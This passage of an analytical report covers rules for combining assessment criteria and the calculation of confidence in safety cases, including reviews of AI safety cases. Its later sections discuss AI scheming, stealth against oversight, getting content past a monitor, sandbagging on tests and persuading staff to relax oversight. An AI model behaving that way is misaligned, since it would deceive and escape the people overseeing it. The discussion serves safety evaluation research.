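Yocarini tried three standards, with required means of 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5. Across them, the conjunctive rule failed 31% to 42% of qualified students and passed 7% to 21% of unqualified ones. The purely compensatory rule failed 2% to 5% of qualified students but passed 44% to 62% of unqualified ones. At the strictest standard, the conjunctive rule made fewer mistakes overall (10% against 23%), largely because very few students truly met a standard of 6.5 in every course, so failing nearly everybody was usually correct. Even then, only 44% of the students it passed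 were qualified. If sound work is rare enough, a strict rule can reject most unsound work and still accept more unsound work than sound.

In each row, "qualified" means that a student's true abilities would satisfy that row's rule. The table therefore measures how well each rule applies its own standard when grades contain error. It doesn't show which standard a university should adopt. Yocarini also assumed that students would study the same way under every rule, which is doubtful for students and even more doubtful for a model that training adapts to the rule.

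Other simulations found more support for compensatory scoring. Douglas and Mislevy (2010), in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, found more false passes and more false fails under a conjunctive rule, and the gap widened as they added tests. Douglas's earlier dissertation, *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, likewise found that adding up the scores worked well in almost all conditions. Yocarini did not find such a clear effect from the number of tests, and found that strict minimums reduce false passes.

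Chester concluded in 2003 that the choice of measures matters as much as the rule for combining them, and Yocarini's results support this. Haladyna and Hess noted in 1999 that the reliability of a total score depends on how closely the tests are correlated. Yocarini therefore recommends letting high marks offset low ones within groups of related courses, but less so as courses become more specialised. In a research plan, clarity and organisation could reasonably offset each other, but neither has much to do with whether the measurements are valid.

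Retakes reduce false failures but let more unqualified candidates pass. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and one practical exam, each fairly reliable. According to their model, 2.3% of the students truly fell short on at least one exam, and a single round would fail about 82% of these students and 3.5% of the qualified ones. Because unqualified students were rare, only 36% of those who failed would be unqualified. Allowing two retakes of each exam would cut the false failure rate to 0.2%, but the exams would then fail only 47% of unqualified students.

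Möltner and colleagues assumed that students learn nothing between attempts, so the fall to 47% comes from luck alone. An AI system can resubmit its work far more often than a student can resit an exam. If each check catches a flaw 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a flawed plan resubmitted unchanged has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. A resubmitted plan should therefore have to resolve the original finding as well as pass a new check.

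### A second independent check

Retakes let work through if it passes once. Letting a veto stand only if a second judge also finds the flaw has the same effect, and the author doesn't have to resubmit. Two independent judges will both wrongly fail a sound plan on a given criterion 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so 97.5% of sound plans pass all ten criteria instead of 60%. But if each judge catches a real flaw 80% of the time, both catch it only 64% of the time, so the chance of missing the flaw rises from 20% to 36%.

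Other ways of combining the judges give different trade-offs.

| A criterion fails if | False failures per criterion | Sound plans that pass ten criteria | Real flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only judge fails it | 5% | 60% | 80% |
| Both of two judges fail it | 0.25% | 97.5% | 64% |
| At least two of three judges fail it | 0.7% | 93% | 90% |
| Either of two judges fails it | 9.75% | 36% | 96% |

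Requiring two of three judges to fail a criterion is better in both respects than relying on a single judge, but every criterion then needs at least two marks, and a third when the first two disagree. If two judges must both fail a criterion, the second only has to mark the criteria that the first has failed. For sound plans with ten criteria each, that averages one criterion for every two plans.

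Lowering the pass mark for a single judge would take even less work, but would be much less effective. If the errors are normal and equally large for sound and flawed work, reducing false failures from 5% to 0.25% would cut the share of flaws caught from 80% to 37%. If two judges mark the criterion and the pass mark applies to their average, they would catch 76% of flaws at the same 0.25% rate of false failures. Averaging is therefore useful even for a veto, provided that it combines only different judges' marks on the same criterion.

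Whether a second judge should be able to cancel a veto depends on the stakes. Suppose 2% of plans have a certain decisive flaw. When one judge reports it, the probability that it is real is only 25%, because most reports come from the far more numerous plans without the flaw. A second report raises the probability to 84%, and a second judge who finds nothing lowers it to 6%. Under the threshold B/(B + L), a 6% chance still justifies rejection if the possible loss is more than about 15 times the possible gain. For a flaw that serious, one report should be enough to hold the plan until someone establishes whether the flaw is real, even if a second judge disagrees.

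These figures assume that the judges err independently. But two copies of the same AI model may misread the same sentence, and two human reviewers may both trust the same faulty reference. If the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.5, requiring both to agree leaves false failures at 2.6% per criterion, and only 77% of sound plans pass. The share of flaws caught rises to 72%, because the second judge now tends to repeat the first. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the second check changes nothing, so 60% of sound plans pass and 80% of flaws are caught. When either judge alone can fail a criterion, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the share of flaws caught from 96% to 88%.

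The second judge should not see the first verdict, and should ideally use different evidence or a different method, to keep their errors separate. For example, one reviewer could read the argument for flaws, and another could then try to reproduce the calculation. Möltner and colleagues suggest a similar approach for exams, in which students take a first test with a high pass mark and the remaining students take a second, with questions chosen to separate the barely qualified from the unqualified. The detection rate also needs to be measured, since the 80% used here is only an example and AI judges can do much worse on particular kinds of flaw.

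### Writing a mixed rule

A mixed rule should have few vetoes, kept for decisive flaws, because each extra veto means that more sound plans are wrongly rejected. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of sound plans on each of three vetoes, 86% of sound plans pass all three. The figure rises to 99% if a second judge must confirm each failure.

Each veto needs a written test that two judges could apply the same way. "The plan claims that a treatment causes an effect, but it has no comparison group" is a better test than "The method is weak", which a judge could use to fail anything unfamiliar. The judge should have to identify the claim and explain what is missing. If the test uses a numerical mark, the cut-off should be well below the mark that ordinary good work deserves. If work deserves 0.7 and its marks have a standard deviation of 0.1, a cut-off of 0.6 wrongly fails it 16% of the time, compared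 with 2% for a cut-off of 0.5.

The author should then have a right of reply. A judge may have overlooked the comparison group in an appendix, and the author is most likely to know where it is. A different judge should decide whether the reply meets the written test. A reply also gives flawed work another chance to get through, especially if the author is an AI model that writes persuasively. The reply should therefore have to point to something the new judge can check.

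Plans that survive the vetoes are scored by their average mark, with marks on a common scale and equal weights unless there is enough data to fit better ones. They may still need a minimum average, which funders set at different levels. The people who choose the criteria need not be the people who give the marks. Dawes recounts that when Denver's police wanted new ammunition in the 1970s, officials and their critics argued over particular bullets until two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, separated the choice of criteria from the rating of bullets. Policymakers chose three criteria: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each, and the researchers added the ratings with equal weights. All sides accepted the chosen bullet, which stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them seriously.

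Judges should publish the mark for each criterion along with their decision. Readers cannot tell from the average alone whether the marks were even or included one very low mark, as plan A's did, and anyone who depends on the criterion with the low mark needs to know. With the separate marks, a reader who has more to lose can also apply a stricter veto than the judge did.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars up to five stars for safety, uses a similar mixed scheme. It marks a car out of 100 in each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash. Points add up within a stage, so strengths can offset weaknesses. In crash protection, for example, frontal impact is worth 40 points and rear impact only 5. Across stages, Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment* (2026) applies the "worst score principle". To be eligible for a given number of stars, a car must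 reach the required score in every stage, so excellent crash protection cannot make up for poor crash avoidance.

Each star level has its own minimum for each of the four stages, so the stages need not share a scale. The stages contain many tests but have only these four minimums, so errors in individual tests can partly cancel before any cut-off applies. Adding points within a stage could still hide a serious weakness in one part of it. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* describes "backstops", which limit the star rating in addition to the stage minimums.

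Website security grades show how much the choice of vetoes can matter. SSL Labs, which grades websites' encryption, drops a site to F if its security certificate has been revoked and to T if the name on the certificate doesn't match the site. According to Qualys' *Grades Calculation Process*, the related product Certificate View uses the SSL Labs guide but does not lower the grade for either defect. The same site can therefore fail on one service and keep a good grade on the other. Both defects are easy to establish, so the difference comes mainly from the choice of vetoes, not from errors in marking.

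## How much confidence a chain of safety claims can carry

The designer of a rubric can choose how to combine its marks. The choice is narrower in a safety case whose marks are probabilities, because the probabilities of the separate claims limit the probability that they are all true, and an average can fall outside those limits.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers write safety cases partly because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. Critical failures in a commercial aircraft must occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that showing this by tests alone would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Developers therefore also need an argument for expecting few faults.

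A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this system is safe enough to release", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Evidence usually enters in two steps. A test report might first support a claim about what was measured, such as that the tests reached every part of a program. That claim then supports one about something useful, such as that the program contains no dormant code that a fault could activate. Some steps also need a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the conclusion to follow. For example, the claim that a system is safe because it deals with every hazard on a list needs the side-claim that the list is complete.

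*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) works through part of a safety case for an AI system that might help people carry out cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. That claim rests on three narrower ones: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and the developer shuts the system down within one day of the case's top claim becoming false. The side-claim is that these steps follow one another without delay. The evidence for the third claim is a successful test of the emergency shutdown.

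A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case, and Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A rebutting defeater challenges a claim directly, as when a reviewer points out that earlier attacks went unnoticed for months. An undermining defeater challenges the quality of the evidence, as when nobody kept proper records of the shutdown test. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For instance, the test may have gone well, but managers might ignore the protocol when a real shutdown would cost the company money.

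### Necessary claims and separate legs

Suppose a safety case needs four claims to be true, and reviewers give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5. The average is 0.84 and the minimum is 0.5. If the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is the product, 0.43.

The probability that all four claims are true cannot be higher than 0.5, the probability of the weakest claim, because whenever all four are true, the weakest one is true. The same reasoning applies to each of the other claims, so the lowest of the four probabilities is an upper limit.

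There is also a lower limit. The four claims fail to hold together only if at least one of them is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate doubts. Here the doubts are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.5, which add up to 0.65, so all four claims are true with a probability of at least 0.35. In general, if the claims have probabilities c₁ to cₙ, then

1 − [(1 − c₁) + … + (1 − cₙ)] ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ)

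with 0 in place of the left-hand side if it is negative. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. They require no assumption about how the claims depend on one another, and both limits are attainable. The probability is 0.5 if the three stronger claims are true whenever the weak one is, and 0.35 if no two claims are ever false together.

Confidence in the whole chain therefore cannot be as high as the average of 0.84, and is at most the weakest-link figure of 0.5. If the possible loss from a false claim (L) is three times the possible gain (B), the threshold for rejecting the case, B/(B + L), is 25% doubt. The doubt implied by the average is only 16%, so a reviewer using it would accept a case whose real doubt is at least 50%.

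A chain needs every claim to hold, but when a conclusion has two separate arguments, or legs, either may be enough to establish it. In that case, the probability that at least one leg holds is no lower than the probability of the stronger one. Two legs at 0.9 therefore give at least 0.9. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so at least one holds with probability 0.99.

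| | Four necessary claims (0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.5) | Two legs (0.9, 0.9) | Two legs (0.9, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| If independent | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Lowest possible | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Highest possible | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last column, both the average and the minimum are too low to be possible. Either rule would lower a developer's score for adding a second leg at 0.5 to one at 0.9, although the second leg cannot weaken the first.

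If necessary claims tend to fail together, the chance that they all hold rises towards the probability of the weakest claim, for given individual probabilities. The same tendency weakens an argument with separate legs, because one problem can defeat several legs at once, as when a model hides its abilities from two tests. If that possibility makes up half of the 10% doubt about each leg, the chance that both fail is about 5.3%, compared with 1% if they failed independently.

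### Pollock's weakest-link principle

In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), the philosopher John Pollock argues that an argument is as strong as the weakest of its premises and of the reasons that connect them to the conclusion. He rejected probabilities as a measure of that strength. Pollock was designing OSCAR, an artificial agent that draws conclusions it may later have to withdraw, and needed a way to decide how firmly it should hold each of them.

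Pollock objects that probabilities would make it impossible to reason from many uncertain premises. If a hundred independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is only 0.37. Yet an engineer building a bridge will readily use a hundred measurements to size a girder. Pollock assumes that deduction from justified beliefs leads to justified conclusions, however many beliefs go into it. On that assumption, adding premises can weaken a conclusion only if one of the new premises is weaker than all the old ones.

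The main objection to Pollock's rule is that the risk of error does build up. If each of 100 measurements has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, even if the engineer is right to trust each one. Without independence, the Fréchet bounds allow the chance that all 100 are right to be anywhere from 0 to 99%, and Pollock's rule picks the top of that range. A simpler explanation of the bridge example is that girders have safety margins and small errors in different measurements partly cancel. The design therefore does not need every measurement to be exactly right, whereas a safety case that depends on every claim being true has no such margin.

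Pollock could reply that a degree of justification is not meant to be a probability, and one of the paper's own examples supports this. Two lotteries each include a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The first lottery has ten tickets, and each of the other nine has about a one-in-nine chance. The second has 10,000 tickets, so all the others are unlikely to win too. Pollock holds that we are less justified in believing that the one-in-a-million ticket will lose in the second lottery, although its chance of winning is the same in both. This may be a sensible way for an agent to decide what to believe, but a company weighing a possible loss against a possible gain needs the probability.

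The lotteries also led Pollock to change his view of defeaters. In 1995 he had treated defeat as all or nothing, so a defeater weaker than the argument it attacked had no effect. In the 2001 paper he instead subtracts the defeater's strength from the argument's, down to a minimum of zero. Even without adopting this exact formula, a reviewer of a safety case can accept that a doubt too weak to defeat a claim should still lower confidence in it.

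For separate arguments with the same conclusion, or legs, Pollock takes the maximum, which is the lowest figure that the Fréchet bounds allow. The principle is therefore as cautious as possible about legs, though it is as optimistic as possible about chains of necessary claims. The caution is needed because agreement can make a conclusion more or less credible. A second report that a president has been killed normally makes the news more credible, but it would make the news less credible in a community where people back each other up only when they are lying. A reviewer should therefore see all the evidence before assigning probabilities to the legs.

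An older version of the principle avoids the main objection because it treats the strength of the weakest link as an upper limit on the strength of the conclusion, as the Fréchet bounds do. Pollock's version sets the two equal. *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation* (Pardo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the philosopher Thomas Reid, who wrote in 1786 that the evidence for the last conclusion in a chain "can be no greater than that of the weakest link".

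Pardo and colleagues also describe a problem with comparing arguments that share their weakest step. Suppose two arguments with opposite conclusions start from the same doubtful test, but one reasons from it much more carefully. The weakest-link rule scores them equally because the test is the weakest step in both. A later variant, disjoint weakest link, leaves out the shared step and compares the weakest of the remaining ones. This identifies the better argument, but doubt about the test still limits how far anyone should trust that argument.

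### Twelve formulas and their counterexamples

Since the 1990s, engineers have proposed many ways of calculating confidence in a safety case from confidence in its parts. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of each claim depends on others. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which separate disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. One used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each published example and then altered it to see whether the method would give an implausible answer.

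They found such a counterexample for nine of the twelve methods. Only two of the proposals included any empirical assessment. The others relied mainly on an example where the calculation gave a plausible result.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reviews the main counterexamples. One has about twenty claims, all strong except for one that is very weak. If nineteen claims were at 95% and one at zero, the average would still be 90%. Another shows that the result can depend on how the author divides the argument. Two claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the first into ten claims, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. In a third, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, while the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Methods that resemble a product had the opposite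 problem, because one slightly weaker claim, or just more claims, could lower the result sharply.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether a critical system can enter service. Their counterexamples show that a method sometimes fails, which is a serious defect in a calculation meant to catch rare flaws. The counterexamples do not show how often it fails, or whether it does worse than reviewers who use no formula. Graydon and Holloway say that a claim that a method is better on average would need support from controlled experiments or historical studies.

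### Soundness first, then a number

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come from applying formulas to arguments that nobody has checked. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, is a mixed rule with a logical check as the veto. Reviewers first decide whether each claim is true and whether each step follows from the claims beneath it. They calculate a probability only if the whole argument passes.

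Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) require a case to be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers have considered objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may stay in the case if the developer records them and shows that the risk is negligible, but small doubts can add up. For example, ten warnings from a program-checking tool that people have to review by hand might be acceptable, but a hundred might not.

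This answers the example with twenty claims, since reviewers would reject the very weak claim before anyone took an average. It also answers the hazard example, because Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. With 90% confidence in the other claims, overall confidence is 89.9% if the list is almost certainly complete and 0.009% if it almost certainly is not. They regard the example with ten smaller claims as contrived. They argue that if a developer divided one set of tests into ten, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole.

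The reply is weaker for claims that are doubtful but not obviously false. Reviewers would presumably not accept a claim with a probability of 0.5, but they might accept one at 0.85 as true, and the method sets no general cut-off. Four independent claims at 0.85 could all pass the logical check, yet the chance that all four are true is only 52%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that logic alone cannot show that one accepted claim is less certain than another, and they use the probabilities to find the less certain ones.

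In their 2025 method, the calculation depends on how the claims are related. The table shows the method applied to three claims with confidence levels of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the claims relate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | at least 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| All necessary, each building on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.9, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
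| Each covers a separate, equal share of the possible problems | Average | 0.85 |
| The strongest covers everything that the others cover | Maximum | 0.90 |
| Each covers the same problems in an independent way | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three probabilities can therefore give anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so a mistake about the argument's structure can matter far more than a mistake about one of them.

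Averaging is correct when the claims cover separate situations of which only one will arise. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else. Confidence that the system deals with each is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This is the right answer if the system will face only one situation, with those shares of risk as the probabilities. But if "safe" means that the system can deal with all three, every claim must hold, and the probability of that is between 65% and 80%. A company that releases an AI model to millions of users should expect it to meet every common hazard, so this range will often be more relevant than the average.

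The calculation for separate legs can also go wrong. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are independent and different enough, which leaves 89.5%, less than testing gave by itself. But if the methods share weaknesses, the developer still has the 95% from testing, so the combined figure should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

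For claims with more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network built for the particular case. Their example is software that has passed its tests, where the result depends partly on the procedure for judging whether each output is correct. With the probabilities they assumed, faulty software would pass 33% of the time. Checking beforehand that the specification was clear enough to test against reduced this to 13%. They admit that the numbers were "plucked from the air", and value the exercise for showing which assumption weakened the case most.

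People who write and review safety cases mostly don't use such calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners from industries including cars, aviation and defence. All 19 had used some form of review, 12 had used defeaters and 9 had used checklists. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 held negative views of numerical methods, one held a positive view, and five had no opinion or were unclear. Some doubted that a single number could represent the qualitative information in a case. The interviewers recruited from their own professional contacts, so the proportions may not be typical.

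The interviews give some support to searching for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case. One practitioner's organisation had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product when it first searched for defeaters. It found about 25 new problems, about 12 of which were hard to fix. But practitioners also told Diemert and colleagues that it is unclear when to stop looking. Bloomfield and Rushby say the search can stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains. Reviewers still have to judge whether that is true, and they may feel just as confident when they have run out of ideas as when there are no flaws left to find.

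### Putting numbers on an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to the seven-day shutdown claim, using illustrative probabilities. After allowing for side-claims, these were 48% for detecting an attack in time, 81% for updating the safety case and 56% for shutting the system down. The doubts about the three steps add up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence in the whole claim is zero. Multiplying the probabilities gives 22%. Averaging them gives 62%, even though the first step alone is more likely to fail than succeed.

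Barrett and colleagues describe both calculations as assuming independence. Only the product generally requires that assumption, and Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that it does not require it here. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so their product is by definition the probability that all three succeed, and 22% is exact if the inputs are right.

This small part of the safety case has seven components, counting evidence and side-claims. Barrett and colleagues also calculated that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, by either of their two methods. With seventy components, each would need about 99.93%. They doubt that anyone could reach such levels for claims about future events, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system.

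Under both methods, every added uncertain claim lowers the total, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby gave this kind of extreme conservatism as a reason for no longer recommending either method for general use. However, the thorough case's low score can be justified. A claim the argument needs is just as doubtful when the author leaves it unstated, and the careless case scores better only because the reviewer has not counted all its doubts.

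To get these probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 simulated experts, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different assigned roles. The simulated experts gave estimates, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised their own. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to the cyberattack case was valid. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth was 19%, for the defeater that models scheme and get around the training used to reveal their abilities.

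If these estimates are right, there is at most a 27% chance that none of the eight defeaters is valid, because the most likely one has a 73% chance of being valid. This limit holds whether or not the defeaters are independent. If they are independent, the chance is about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters, so these figures describe an unfinished case.

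They were encouraged by the panel's consistency, since the estimates from ten repeated runs had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points. But copies of one model can share a mistake, as two AI judges can. Consistency shows only that another team could reproduce the estimate, so checking its accuracy still requires a comparison with known outcomes. The test questions were also general forecasts with no particular connection to safety cases.

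### Evidence that shares its errors

Shared mistakes become a larger problem when AI systems produce the evidence as well as the estimates. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI models does the research needed to show that the next is safe. The result would be an overall safety assessment in the form of an estimated probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the models doing the research are honest and every individual paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

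In their example, an AI system writes ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each paper has a 10% chance of being wrong and that any one correct paper would settle the question. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if the shared theory has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers are wrong if it is, that chance is at least 5%.

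Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error. The AI systems doing the research may share weights, training data and a training process. The people reviewing their work may share biases, and the research itself may reuse the same methods and assumptions. Reviewers can easily spot two papers that use the same technique, but other connections are harder to find. Checking arguments in pairs is not enough. Suppose two independent arguments each fail half the time, and a third fails whenever the first two both hold or both fail. No two arguments have correlated failures, yet all three fail together a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent arguments would.

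The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it could not would fail at once.

A formula in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper shows why more evidence of the same kind adds little. If E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence for a claim C, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left-hand side is the factor by which the second piece raises confidence in the claim. Suppose a model has passed one test and has a 98% chance of passing another very similar one, whether or not the claim is true. The right-hand side is then at most 1/0.98, so a second pass multiplies confidence by no more than about 1.02. A different kind of test, whose result is harder to predict from the first, could add much more.

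Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI research to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems can also produce far more papers than people have time to read carefully. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose a mistake, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovered the error.

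One response would be to base the assessment on a few key papers, which would leave fewer dependencies to work out, but if an AI system chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice. Methods for supervising capable AI, such as debate between models, break a hard question into parts that people can check more easily. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods cannot properly recombine these parts when their uncertainties are correlated. They suggest borrowing Bayesian networks from work on safety cases, and testing AI systems on sets of related events to measure how well they combine evidence that is not independent.

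## How outside reviewers treated flaws in AI companies' safety cases

Outside reviewers have examined published safety arguments from two AI companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found serious flaws in parts of both. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument judged that it did not justify its conclusion. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, accepted Anthropic's conclusions in three reviews, even when it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The two arguments had different structures, but the reviewers were also answering different questions.

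### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming by the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm even if its goals were bad, because severe harm needs two abilities and the model lacked at least one of them. One is being as good as the most skilled humans at stealth, which means acting without the people in charge noticing. The other is basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.

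DeepMind's safety case has two parts, one about stealth and one about situational awareness. Each part holds only if severe harm requires the ability and the model lacks it. To support the claim that severe harm requires stealth, DeepMind argued that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. For situational awareness, it cited expert consensus. As evidence that the model lacked these abilities, it used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

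Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied the Assurance 2.0 method to this safety case. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. They first read the case separately to avoid groupthink. Two then searched one branch each for defeaters and criticised each other's findings, while in parallel the team examined the evidence, the ways a model could cause harm, and counter-arguments. The team set out to show that the system was not safe, because a developer's own staff tend to look for confirmation. It listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted in its paper.

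### Which leg each objection removes

The reviewers argued that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, because users might supply the relevant information in a prompt, or careless staff might give it a privileged account or leave passwords where it could find them. One of the two sources DeepMind cited for expert consensus also describes failures that need no situational awareness, such as reward hacking. If this objection is right, showing that Gemini lacks situational awareness does not show that it is safe, but the part of the safety case about stealth is unaffected.

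Another objection is that a model might not need stealth to cause severe harm. A model that understood its situation but could not hide its actions might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or might act openly with their support. The reviewers also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. One bad change can get past normal checks without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

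The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples are weaker than they first appear. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half that amount of money. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was mainly about deliberate sabotage. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that ordinary checks can miss a single change with enormous consequences. A saboteur could try to disguise a harmful change as the same kind of mistake, which would take some stealth but perhaps not as much as the most skilled humans have.

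| Objection | Leg about stealth | Leg about situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Users or staff can supply the information the model needs | Survives | Removed |
| A model can persuade people or act openly | Removed | Survives |
| One accepted change can cause severe harm by accident | Removed | Removed |
| Few of the stealth tests are informative | Weakened | Survives |
| Most of the awareness tests are alike | Survives | Weakened |
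| The model may have done badly on purpose | Weakened | Weakened |

Suppose a reviewer gives the premise that harm requires stealth a probability of 0.5 and each of the other three premises 0.9. The weakest-link score is 0.5, which is too low because the leg about situational awareness alone has a probability of at least 0.8. If the reviewer gives 0.5 to both premises about what harm requires, the average is still 0.7. But those premises could fail for the same reason, for instance because the software around the model supplies both abilities. The whole case would then have a probability of at most 0.5, so the average would be too high.

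Barrett and colleagues suggested replacing the "or" in DeepMind's argument with an "and", so that DeepMind would have to show that the model has neither stealth nor situational awareness. This would answer the objections about a model with only one of these abilities, provided that severe harm requires at least one. It would not cover accidents, which may require neither. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, the agent changes some settings, and a colleague approves the change without seeing that it could bring down Google's cloud service. The agent could cause this outcome without stealth or situational awareness, though both would help. To exclude such cases, DeepMind would also have to narrow its conclusion to harm caused by scheming.

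Requiring the model to lack both stealth and awareness would also make the case depend on two sets of tests instead of one. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim that the model lacked stealth. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other, it had to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. Two other tests weakly suggested that the model could act stealthily. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. For both stealth and awareness, they found moderate support for the claim that the model failed at the tested behaviour, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in real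 use.

Both legs of the argument would also be unsupported if the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility, but its paper gave no argument for ruling it out.

### The verdict and the scope of the claim

The reviewers concluded that the case had "important gaps and shortcomings" for a decision with such high stakes. They did not calculate a level of confidence because defeaters (objections to the argument) remained unresolved. They said that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing further work. This process would resemble a veto with a right of reply, and would avoid months of assessing the details of an argument in which one step fails.

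Part of the problem was that DeepMind's safety case did not have a clear scope. Its diagram claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the abstract said "almost certainly incapable" and most of the text was about scheming. The paper did not define severe harm, or say whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also treated the case as valid for immediate successor models within four months, but did not name a measurable change that would end its validity sooner.

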